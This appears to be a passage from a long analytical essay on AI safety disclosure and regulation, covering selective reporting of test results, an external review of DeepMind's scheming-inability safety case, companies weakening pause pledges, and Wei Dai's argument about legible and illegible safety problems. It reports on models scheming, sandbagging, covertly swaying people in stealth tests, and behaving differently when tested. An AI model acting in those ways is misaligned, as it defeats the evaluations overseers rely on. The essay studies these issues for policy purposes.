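Google had a similar dispute that month over whether a model was new enough to need new tests. On 12 February it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

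When The Midas Project asked for the new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the tests of that model still applied. It later said that it had also done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

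Google did not confirm that inference in its answers. Even if Deep Think ran on the older model, its score had more than doubled, and the public had only Google's word that the additional tests had gone well. A regulator could not have judged from a one-sentence assurance what Google had tested or how thoroughly.

### When silence gives a company away

Economists have a reason to expect companies to publish bad results voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave the box unlabelled but may not lie about its contents. If the box is full, the seller will say so to get the best price. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99 apples, so a seller with 99 will label it as well, and so on down to the empty box. Buyers can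 infer from a label promising "at least six" that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

The economist Paul Milgrom independently reached the same conclusion that year. It implies that if an official knows a company tested an AI model for loss of control, and the system card leaves out the result, the official should assume the result was the worst possible. A company that expects this will publish any better result.

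The argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has counted the apples. If an official doesn't know whether a company ran a test, the company can stay silent about a bad result and look as if it never ran the test.

Grossman's argument also depends on claims that others can easily check. A doctor can prove where he studied, but he can't easily prove that he is "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A company's claim that its model would never act against the company is more like the second claim. For qualities that are hard to prove, Grossman suggests a warranty, which works because the seller of a bad product would expect to pay out on it. A warranty against extinction would not work this way, because nobody could collect on it.

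A clean result can be much weaker evidence of safety than it looks if the company ran other tests and didn't report them. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous system 20 per cent of the time. If a company runs it five times on such a system, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one clean result is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The company could publish that result, describe the test accurately, and leave out the other four runs.

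The table shows what an official could conclude from one published clean result if they previously thought that 10 per cent of such systems were dangerous. It assumes that the test gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of safe systems.

| What the company did | Chance that the system is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Ran the test once and got a clean result | 2.4% |
| Ran it five times and published a clean result because it had at least one | 7% |
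| Ran it five times, with one clean result and four alarms | 99% |

An official who sees one clean result and does not know about the other runs would probably estimate 2.4 per cent. If the official knew there had been five runs, and took the company's silence about the other four as a sign that they had raised alarms, the same result would be close to proof of danger.

A company can give false assurance without intending to deceive anyone. Its staff might try several versions of a test, decide that the ones raising alarms were badly designed, and report the version they trusted. They might also keep retraining a model until it passed. That is a sensible way to fix a model, but it also selects for models whose faults the test can't detect.

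Medicine has had a problem with selective reporting for decades. *The Whole Truth?* (2018) cites an estimate that nearly half of the clinical trials of treatments now in use remain unpublished, and that trials with positive outcomes are twice as likely to be published as others. Some drug companies have responded by promising to register all their trials in advance and publish every result.

Companies can also select which comparison to show. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a salesman with a chart on which one furnace has a lower lifetime cost. A wary buyer would wonder what the other charts looked like, and an official reading a system card could likewise ask about benchmarks it leaves out. Not everyone is so wary. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment on selective evidence, people playing researchers manipulated their samples much as theory predicted,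 but those playing evaluators departed significantly from the theory. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the evidence.

Some models give more favorable results for hidden testing. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) models a company whose research effort nobody else can see. Because its audience is suspicious, the company has to do more research than it otherwise would, and in equilibrium it discloses everything it finds. The extra research can benefit society, so a law requiring disclosure could do harm. This result depends on officials being as suspicious as the theory assumes.

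*Hidden testing and selective disclosure of evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) studies a company and a decision-maker who would agree about a product if they knew for certain whether it was safe, although the decision-maker has the higher safety standard. Private testing can help both sides in this case, because the company may find a fault that convinces even it to withdraw the product. The assumption that both would agree if they were certain fits extinction better than most harms, since a developer's staff would die along with everyone else. But private testing helps only if the tests can persuade the company that the danger is real, and the evidence on loss of control is weakest on that point.

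### Testing until the official says yes

A company that publishes every result can still influence a regulator's decision by choosing when to stop testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and an official who decides whether to approve its product. Both see the results as they arrive, and the company benefits from approval whether or not the product is good. The company tests until the evidence is just strong enough for the official to approve, or gives up when success looks too unlikely to justify the cost.

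Suppose that half of 1,000 products are dangerous, that testing costs almost nothing, and that an official will approve a product once it is 95 per cent likely to be safe. Companies with safe products keep testing until they reach 95 per cent, so all 500 win approval. About 26 dangerous products also reach 95 per cent by luck, and their makers then stop testing because they have nothing to gain from further tests, which would have exposed the danger.

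The official has made no mistake, since 26 out of 526 is about the 5 per cent risk of error that the official was willing to accept. But if approving and rejecting seem equally good to the official when the chance of error is 5 per cent, the official does no better on average than by rejecting everything, and the benefit of all this testing goes to the companies.

American drug regulation moved away from this arrangement after two disasters. In the 1930s, about 106 people died from a medicine containing a toxic solvent. A 1938 law then created a formal approval process that let the Food and Drug Administration ask for more evidence. After thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad, reforms in 1962 led to a system in which the agency can set its standard before research starts. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, an official who can commit to a standard in advance gets complete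 information if testing is free and nobody minds waiting.

Testing is rarely free, and this considerably changes the paper's advice. A strict official who pays none of the cost may demand so much evidence that companies abandon good products. When research is expensive enough, society can do better by leaving more power with the company.

Even in the version of the model that gives the company the most power, someone else has to accept the product after seeing the evidence. But under the AI laws in California, New York and the EU, no official has to approve a release, so the company needs only enough evidence to satisfy itself and discourage officials from stepping in later.

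### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how people are using and monitoring it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done poorly on tests of both, so DeepMind concluded that it could not scheme successfully even if it tried.

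Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined whether this argument was sound. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case before.

The reviewers had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified what its main claim meant before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They thank DeepMind's Mary Phuong for the clarification, but the main text of the review records no response to the findings.

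The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering for finding "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a step in the argument. Each reviewer first read the case alone, so that the group's opinion would not influence them. Then they worked together to identify their own routes to disaster, check the logic, weigh the test results and build opposing arguments. They tried to show that the system was unsafe because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence in its favour.

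The reviewers focused on DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no case studies or detailed analysis to support this, and offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases a single bad change got past ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything.

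These examples count against DeepMind's broadest claim, that its model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but they are weaker evidence about loss of control. Both were accidents that people could repair, whereas a system trying to escape control permanently would have to overcome people trying to stop it. The Knight Capital loss was also below $1 billion, the reviewers' own threshold for severe financial harm.

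The reviewers' criticisms of the loss-of-control tests are more serious. Nine of DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness were versions of the same problem, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a settings file. Most of the tests also covered a single session, so they could miss awareness that a model built up over time. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's conclusion. They counted two others as weak evidence against it. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without being detected.

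Overall, they judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these skills in DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use, where it might have tools, memory and other supporting software. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They also could not tell what harm counted as "severe", who would oversee the model, or whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They had to write their own definition of severe harm and draw their own diagram of the system before they could assess its safety.

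DeepMind deserves credit for making this criticism possible. The reviewers call its case unusually explicit and say the gaps reflect the state of the field. DeepMind had already listed many of the doubts, including possible sandbagging and the small number of people in its human comparisons. The reviewers did not show that the model was dangerous, and they judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be too harsh for a research paper.

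An official who read only the conclusion, that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of this harm, would have been more confident than the evidence justified. The correction also came late. DeepMind expected its argument to cover models released within about four months, but the review appeared almost a year after the safety case, when Google was already offering newer models.

### Changing the rules

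In its framework, Anthropic once promised more clearly than any other company in the industry to pause development if a model became dangerous enough to need a safeguard that Anthropic could not provide. Collman and colleagues observed that by March 2025 the company had removed an earlier commitment to plan its finances for such a pause. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause.

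Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky explained the change by saying that the old rule put pressure on the company's judgement of its own models. If so, the change could help, because staff have less reason to avoid finding a bad result when it no longer threatens to stop the company's work. But officials lose a fixed consequence they could have held the company to.

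Anthropic had also written a document called the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, California cannot enforce Anthropic's most detailed promises. An auditor could correctly report that the company had followed its legal framework, but that would be little evidence of safety.

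In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. As a group, the companies scored lowest on protection against existential danger.

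The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and its panel included prominent researchers who share its concerns. The grades also partly measure openness, because they rely mainly on public documents and a survey that four of the companies did not answer. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let anyone download and adapt their models, since customers can add their own safety controls. The finding about pauses is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

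### What banks did with their own risk models

Banking has much better data on what happens when a company's own risk estimates determine how strictly regulators treat it. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under international rules that took effect in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default, once supervisors had approved the models. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

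Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this worked in Germany. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved each model. So for several years, a company might have had loans from two banks, only one of which was already using its own estimate to set its capital. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year, so their estimates should have been about the same.

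Where the estimates affected capital, they were 22 to 29 per cent lower. This reduced the capital banks needed for a typical loan by about 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. Actual losses on these loans were similar or higher. Interest rates were also similar or higher, which suggests the banks knew the loans were risky. Across all loans under the new system, required capital would have been €34.7 billion (76 per cent) higher if it had reflected actual defaults.

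The pattern was stronger where banks had more to gain. Banks that were short of capital reported lower risks than other banks for the same borrower in the same year. The gap between required capital and actual losses was also larger under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion. Banks using their own models expanded lending by about 9 per cent relative to other banks, so banks whose estimates were too low benefited from the reform.

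The problem was concentrated in new loans. The researchers found no sign that banks lowered the risk estimate for an existing borrower when a loan moved to the new system. A bank's model might be accurate for its old customers, but once a low estimate became valuable, the bank had a reason to seek out new borrowers whose risk the model underestimated. The researchers think the most natural explanation is that banks exploited their discretion, but they accept that other explanations are possible. They did not assess whether the reform's benefits, such as extra lending, outweighed its drawbacks.

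An AI company does not assess thousands of loans, so a small bias would be less useful to it than to a bank. Its most important results are also few enough for critics to examine individually. But the German supervisors had advantages that AI regulators lack. They approved each bank's model before the bank could use it for regulatory purposes. Some borrowers also defaulted every year, so anyone with the data could compare predictions with outcomes, and no similar record exists for extinction. Even with these advantages, researchers took years to measure the bias.

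### Why companies also publish bad news

Reputation gives AI companies a reason to be honest. They need customers and governments to trust their next model too, so hiding a problem that later became public could hurt them more than disclosing it in an embarrassing system card. DeepMind's openness about the weaknesses of its safety case makes its other claims more credible. Public comparisons of companies may add to this pressure. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them had answered the latest survey after showing little interest at first.

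Liability can also help, because a company that misleads officials risks a lawsuit. But a company can't disclose what it never found out, and SB 53 excuses reasonable, honest mistakes. The threat of a lawsuit therefore discourages companies from lying about tests more than it encourages them to run tests.

A company's safety team can push it to be candid. Team members can leave for a competitor or report a serious danger to California's Attorney General. Many also took the job because they worry about the same risks as the company's critics. But this pressure weakens if the people who worry most leave, and Collman and colleagues say this has happened at some companies.

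Developers do publish unfavorable results. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor and rated the model "Critical" for cyber risk. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment.

Some kinds of bad news are easier for companies to publish than others. When a company reports that its model is dangerously good at hacking, customers also learn that the model is good with computers. Worse monitoring or a higher risk of misalignment has no such appeal to customers, so reporting it is better evidence of candour. An official can reasonably give more weight to clean results from a company that regularly publishes this second kind of bad news, but should still ask for a list of every test the company ran.

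## The argument that solving visible problems leads officials to permit unsafe AI

More candid reporting would give officials a better picture of what a company tested. But a company could still make a catastrophe more likely by solving a safety problem and reporting this accurately. The computer engineer Wei Dai made this argument in November 2025 in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish.

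Dai calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and government policymakers can recognise and understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure, hard to understand, or in a blind spot that most people share. Dai accepts that many problems fall somewhere in between.

### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. Company leaders and officials are unlikely to release a system, or allow its release, while problems they can see appear unsolved.
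2. Much safety work solves those visible problems, and so removes reasons to wait.
3. Other problems that could cause a catastrophe are hidden from the same people, who may permit a system while these remain unsolved.
4. Solving the hidden problems takes time.

Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems leads someone to deploy a very powerful system sooner, which leaves less time to solve hidden problems. He thinks such work has "low or even negative" value for reducing extinction risk, much like research that makes AI more capable.

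Suppose a government would block any model that helps novices make a virus. A safety team trains its model to refuse such requests, tests confirm that it refuses reliably, and the government allows the release. If the model also tends to seek power in situations that nobody in government knows to ask about, the team's work has removed the government's only reason to block a dangerous model.

The first premise is about how a problem looks to officials, who mostly rely on a clean result in a system card to learn that a company has solved it. They will be equally reassured whether the company solved the problem or ran a test that missed it.

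Dai suspected that someone had already made the argument and asked readers for references. One reader pointed to a 2023 talk by the researcher Buck Shlegeris about choosing safety problems that AI companies were not already working on. Holden Karnofsky had also told a story with a similar starting point in Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, in which companies test their systems and must reach some level of "safety" before selling them.

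### Which problems are hidden

When readers asked for examples, Dai found visible problems easy to name. He thought most AI companies would hold back a model that said it wanted to cause human extinction or that helped terrorists build biological weapons. He suggested that the problem most likely to delay an xAI release was probably "wokeness", which shows that a problem can be highly visible without being important.

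Hidden problems are harder to illustrate, because a reader who cannot see a problem will probably dismiss the example. Dai left them out of the original post for this reason, but later published a list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*. Several items concern what AI might do to people:

- An obedient AI system could give someone enormous power, for instance over a future space colony, and the power could corrupt that person's values. Tests of obedience would all come out clean.
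- An AI system could manipulate people without anyone intending it to, by finding arguments that persuade them whether or not they are true.
- People's moral beliefs may partly result from competition for status. An AI system that learned those beliefs faithfully could then carry some of them to frightening conclusions.

Dai also worries that AI systems will give bad answers to philosophical questions that affect the long-term future, and he thinks safety researchers who rely on AI will need it to be good at philosophy. Testers can check whether a program runs, but they have no agreed answers for grading a model's responses to ethical questions. He also argues that AI could go wrong in so many ways that a short pause in development might achieve surprisingly little.

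Most of these problems are about humanity losing control of its future or wasting it, and few describe how everyone would die, so the list only partly overlaps with extinction-level risk. A more direct example might be a model that recognises when it is being tested and hides how it would behave otherwise. Companies already measure this, so they can see a problem that an official who sees only a long list of passed tests may miss.

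Whether a problem counts as hidden therefore depends on who is looking. Dai considers the danger of AI systems seizing power because their goals conflict with ours to be highly visible to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but not to the public or policymakers. The notice for Forethought's 2026 interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, uses a narrower description: crucial issues that almost nobody is aware of. The original definition is more useful for studying regulation, because an official can miss a danger that specialists have discussed for years.

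### Related claims

Three other claims about how safety efforts can backfire are easy to confuse with Dai's. The first is that safety research slows down careful companies more than reckless ones. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for this from four assumptions: companies with better AI improve it faster; cautious companies progress more slowly than reckless ones; reckless companies are more likely to kill everyone; and without regulation, mainly the cautious companies will adopt new safety measures. Each new measure would then help a reckless company take the lead, and investors and better AI tools would widen that lead.

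The post describes the second assumption as perhaps the weakest, and admits that the leading companies still have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. Safety research might also improve even the worst companies a little, or make tests so quick that they barely delay careful companies. Business customers might prefer safer products.

The author's remedy is more lobbying for rules that bind every company. These would stop reckless companies from gaining an advantage but would not solve Dai's problem. If the rules covered only visible dangers, a company that met them would have an official reason to go ahead.

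Martino Lena's criticism of the EU AI Office is a version of the second claim, that companies' own framing of safety narrows what officials ask. In her view, the Office largely enforces definitions that the companies set. Collman and colleagues make a related criticism, that company frameworks cover only foreseeable dangers. This narrowing can happen even if a company solves nothing. If the company publishes a list of dangers and officials treat it as complete, that would help keep other problems hidden. Officials could counter this by writing their own list.

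The third claim is that a safety team reassures officials simply by existing. Some campaigners for stricter rules make this claim after meeting policymakers who assume that the people building AI must know how to make it safe. If the campaigners are right, a company could reassure a government by hiring well-known safety researchers, before those researchers had produced any results. Dai's argument, by contrast, requires officials to think that a particular problem has been dealt with. The campaigners' impressions are weak evidence because they come from private meetings, but a survey of officials could test them.

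### A model with invented numbers

A small calculation shows when Dai's argument would work. It needs three numbers:

- v is the chance that a visible problem would cause a catastrophe if the system were released;
- h is the same chance for a hidden problem;
- a is the chance that officials permit the release.

If the two kinds of problem are independent, and only a permitted system can cause a catastrophe, then:

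P(catastrophe) = a × [1 − (1 − v)(1 − h)]

Suppose v and h are both 10 per cent before any safety work, and officials are 30 per cent likely to permit the system. The chance of catastrophe is 0.30 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.90), or 5.7 per cent. A safety team then reduces the visible risk to 1 per cent. The hidden risk doesn't change, but officials are now 90 per cent likely to permit the system. The chance of catastrophe rises to 0.90 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.90), or 9.8 per cent.

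The safety team's work lowers the risk after release from 19 to about 11 per cent. But officials are now three times as likely to permit release, so the overall risk rises from 5.7 to about 9.8 per cent. The work increases the overall risk only if the chance of permission rises above about 52 per cent (5.7 divided by 10.9). If that chance rose from 30 to 50 per cent, the overall risk would fall slightly.

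The result also depends heavily on the hidden risk, which is the number that people know least about.

| Hidden risk | Chance of catastrophe before the work (30% permission) | Chance of catastrophe after the work (90% permission) | Work does harm if permission rises above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3% | 1.8% | Never |
| 10% | 5.7% | 9.8% | 52% |
| 30% | 11.1% | 27.6% | 36% |

If the safety work raises the chance that officials give permission from 30 to 90 per cent, it does more harm than good when the hidden risk is above about 3.4 per cent. People who agree about how officials behave can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to welcome the work, depending on how common they think hidden problems are.

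False assurance makes the outcome worse. Suppose the company's tests wrongly show that it has solved the visible problem. The visible risk stays at 10 per cent, but the chance that officials grant permission still rises to 90 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is 17.1 per cent.

These figures leave out the benefits of releasing a good system, the possibility that another company or country releases a similar one anyway, and harm during training, before anyone asks for permission. They also count a refusal as final, although a company would normally apply again with the same system or a better one.

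Dai's own version of the argument depends on delay. In a hypothetical case, officials permit release once the visible risk is down to 1 per cent, while the hidden risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by one percentage point for every year that researchers work on it. If the visible problems take eight years to solve, the total risk at release is about 3 per cent. If a burst of safety work solves them in two years, it is about 9 per cent. The delay helps only if someone uses the extra time to work on hidden problems. Otherwise, the risk is about 11 per cent in both cases.

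### Whether visible problems stop anyone

The first premise drew the most objections in the comments on Dai's post. One commenter called it "the halt assumption" and doubted it, because AI companies have many unsolved safety problems and their leaders have not stopped. The commenter's example was xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". About a week later, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI.

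In that example, xAI kept a customer despite an embarrassing fault, but this is weaker evidence of how officials would treat a system they thought might kill people. Another commenter similarly suggested that companies release systems despite known faults partly because current systems aren't very dangerous. But a third expected competition to push leaders into deploying a system even if someone clearly showed them a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic problems.

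Safety work on visible problems is more valuable if officials would permit almost anything. In the model above, work that reduces visible risk from 10 to 1 per cent does harm only if it makes permission more than about 1.74 times as likely. If officials already permit more than about 57 per cent of systems, an increase that large is impossible, because permission can't rise above 100 per cent. For example, if permission rose from 95 to 100 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 18 to about 11 per cent.

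California, New York and the EU do not require approval before release, so the chance that officials "permit" any single release may already be high. If so, Dai's effect on that chance would be small. The effect could be larger when legislators decide whether to write stricter rules, since a record of solved problems might persuade them that no new law is needed.

Dai replied to one sceptic that his argument still works if "visible problems" is replaced with problems that are likely to stop a release. That change makes the logic sound but narrows the argument. If only a few problems would stop a release, most safety work does not bring deployment forward.

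The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's job at Anthropic is a good test of this argument. Dai says he thought of the argument while trying to work out why Carlsmith's move there had made him feel bad. One commenter assumed that Carlsmith would work on Anthropic's model spec, the document describing how its models should behave, and thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would delay a model because of a poor spec. If so, a better spec would reduce the danger without leading Anthropic to release the model any sooner.

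### Whether test results alarm officials instead

Safety teams also find problems, which can make officials more cautious. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* gave the example of research on "jailbreaks", ways of getting around a model's refusals. If attacks keep defeating the defences, the results support stricter policy.

This is a good objection to a broad reading of Dai's argument, but he would probably accept it. He considers making a hidden problem highly visible almost as good as solving it, and a company test that reveals an unexpected danger does that. His argument applies to the next stage, when the company announces that it has fixed the problem.

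Finding and fixing a problem could make officials either more or less wary of AI. Suppose a company discovers that its model deceives users, publishes the finding, and retrains the model until the deception no longer appears in tests. Officials might conclude that such faults are common and ask what else the company has missed. They might instead remember mainly that the company dealt with the fault. The second reaction would lull them, but they would still know about a danger they had not considered before.

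One commenter doubted that problems become visible suddenly enough for Dai's sharp distinction to work. Solving a partly visible problem can also make it easier to understand, because researchers have to describe the problem precisely when they propose and test a remedy. This may help officials see it too.

### Solving easy problems first

Dai reports a different reply from Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI until 2021. Christiano's reply is that researchers may have to solve visible problems before they can solve hidden ones. The example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. RLHF made chatbots more useful and better behaved, but a model could still learn to please people in ways they would object to if they better understood what it was doing.

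In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano writes that it is hard to work productively on more challenging alignment problems without first implementing basic solutions. He also thinks that warnings that RLHF will fail in some speculative way would not convince most audiences if nobody has tried it or observed the failure. Early work on visible problems can therefore help researchers learn about harder problems and persuade people that they exist.

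Dai would question the details of this dependence and how promising the harder research is. He would also ask Christiano whether there are even less visible problems than the ones his research addresses that would be safer and more valuable to work on. That is a reasonable question, but research on RLHF could still be worth doing if it helped with only some hidden problems.

The model gives a rough estimate of how much work on visible problems would have to reduce the hidden risk. If the work raised the chance of permission from 30 to 90 per cent, it would have to cut the hidden risk from 10 to about 5.4 per cent to keep the overall risk the same. A modest reduction would not be enough unless the chance of permission rose less.

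Another commenter's view also supports Christiano's reply. The commenter thought that work on catastrophic risks is most valuable just before AI becomes dangerously capable, because researchers can then demonstrate problems in real models and test their remedies. Those demonstrations would also make the problems more visible, so problems would tend to become visible as researchers made progress on them. Dai had compared visible and hidden problems assuming both were equally easy to work on. If visible ones are usually much easier, avoiding them could mean giving up most of the available progress.

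### Making hidden problems worse

In the discussion under Dai's post, the researcher John Wentworth says he is not very worried that progress on visible problems will make people overconfident. He is more worried that the ways people solve visible problems often make the hidden ones worse, and his main example is RLHF.

RLHF rewards answers that look good to people, including answers with faults that people miss. The faults they notice become rarer, and the remaining ones become harder to find. OpenAI's o3 could be an example, since researchers could not tell whether it had learned to behave well or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

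If Wentworth is right, safety work could do harm even if officials did not change their behaviour. With the chance of permission held at 30 per cent and a safety team again reducing the visible risk from 10 to 1 per cent, the overall risk rises if the same work pushes the hidden risk above about 18 per cent. Better training methods might fix this, but stricter officials would not. Dai's concern would remain even if the training method left hidden problems unchanged.

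Wentworth is also suspicious of arguments, like Dai's, that people should not do something good because others will respond badly. He says the standard answer is that "good things are good", and a more sophisticated one is to work on the bad response itself, though he doesn't necessarily endorse either. Under the second answer, officials would learn to interpret company results better while the safety team continued its work.

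In the same exchange, someone replied that researchers who make AI more capable could use the same defence, since their work also becomes dangerous only when others deploy it too early. Wentworth thinks the cases differ because these researchers build the dangerous thing directly. A safety measure usually does harm only through someone else's later decision, so the case against it needs better evidence about how people will decide.

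### Whether the argument can be tested

No test result can rule out hidden problems, because there may be a danger that nobody thought to test for. A person could therefore go on believing in hidden problems whatever happened.

The charge that a claim is unfalsifiable, meaning that no evidence could count against it, is common in debates about AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make it their main complaint against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book predicts that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the question. They were not responding to Dai, but some of their reasoning applies to his argument.

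Barnett and colleagues imagine a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They argue that the same standard applies to the claim that today's friendly chatbots have murderous goals. In their view, a theory about future AI is credible only if it also makes predictions that people can check in current systems.

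They also think that the most plausible future risks already have direct precedents, such as models that flatter their users or cheat on tasks. If they are right, most serious problems will be visible before they become catastrophic, and Dai's third premise is much weaker. They expect a long period in which AI can resist human control in some circumstances but not others, which would give developers time to notice and correct faults. Companies have improved language models this way since GPT-1, by releasing a model, observing its problems and fixing them in later versions.

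Repeated correction can reveal problems that nobody predicted, but it works only when people notice the fault and the failure is small enough to survive. The cookie comparison is less convincing for AI models that behave differently when tested. Researchers have found this behavior in several models, whereas the colleague has no record of behaving better when watched. These findings are specific evidence that some faults could stay hidden, although they don't show that those faults would be catastrophic.

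Dai's list makes his argument easier to check. He says some of the problems on it have become more visible over the years while others have not. If many of these problems turned out to be serious, that would suggest officials tend to overlook real dangers, but there would be less reason to worry about the rest if most turned out to be trivial or easy to fix. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* asked for this kind of evidence, specifically problems that once seemed obscure and are now obviously important.

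The commenter also argued that Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work if the most visible problems are usually the most important and unsolved problems don't stop companies anyway. The commenter suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and suggested that people could solve most philosophical problems later, with help from an AI system that accepts correction. Dai doubts this because somebody would have to decide how to correct the system, and that person's moral beliefs might be mistaken.

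The remaining claim is that there are important problems nobody has yet listed. No test can settle this in advance, so people can only judge it from how often similar surprises have happened before. An official should probably give it some weight without treating it as a reason to reject every system.

### Whether society will respond as the risk grows

Matthew Barnett, one of the three critics at Mechanize (not the Barnett at MIRI who wrote with Thiergart), argued in 2023 that governments would respond to AI risk better than many safety researchers feared. Governments had begun to write rules while AI still had little effect on the world, and he expected those rules to become much stricter as AI became a larger part of life.

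Some readers replied that those early rules owed a lot to people who had campaigned about AI risk, so we shouldn't assume that governments would act without campaigners. Another reader pointed out that China had regulated parts of AI even though fears of extinction had less influence there.

Barnett's optimism supports Dai's first premise, since it implies that officials react to problems they can see, but it does less to answer the third. In the same discussion, Barnett suggested that the hardest parts of AI risk could be problems that people had barely thought about or found hard to perceive, because these were the least likely to be solved by default. He gave the example of a slow drift in values over the long term. Dai holds a similar view but expects much more of the total risk to come from such problems.

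Growing public concern could make officials more curious about what safety tests leave out, and so less likely to be lulled into a false sense of safety. It could also put more pressure on companies to fix the problems the public worries about, and officials could become more confident in the AI's safety once those problems were fixed.

### What to do if the argument is right

Dai thinks the most important task is to make hidden problems visible, more important than solving either hidden or visible ones. Companies may ignore the solution to a hidden problem because their leaders do not understand why they need it. Making the problem visible gives leaders and officials a reason to wait until it is solved.

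Dai also concludes that work on a hidden problem could become harmful once enough people understand it, if other hidden problems remain, and that researchers should then move on to something more obscure. If they all did this, nobody would be left to solve the visible problems, and safety would depend on officials continuing to refuse permission. This is less of a difficulty for Dai than for most people, because he thinks humanity should not be attempting a transition to advanced AI now. Readers who expect companies to keep going regardless have much more reason to want the visible problems solved.

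One commenter said the post had made them care slightly less about preventing AI from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That seems risky because these dangers, though visible, could still kill enormous numbers of people, and a company that did less to prevent them might release its model anyway.

Dai's advice for safety teams is less drastic. In a reply under *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, he says alignment work inside AI companies will almost by definition deal with visible problems. But he would make exceptions for people who can explain why their work is different or still worth doing, and for those who help colleagues see hidden problems. A safety team could do some of this in its system cards by listing, alongside its results, dangers it does not know how to test for.

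Drawing attention to one hidden problem may not stop officials from permitting unsafe AI, and could even falsely reassure them. Dai criticises MIRI for concentrating on AI systems that seize power because their goals conflict with ours. If someone found a convincing solution to that problem, the public and policymakers might see no further reason to hold AI back, even though other problems remained.

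He therefore agrees with a suggestion from the discussion that decision-makers need to understand, more generally, that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see. An official who accepted this could still use company evidence, which some critics would refuse altogether, but would treat a list of solved problems as incomplete. The official could ask both the company and outside researchers which dangers the company had left out.

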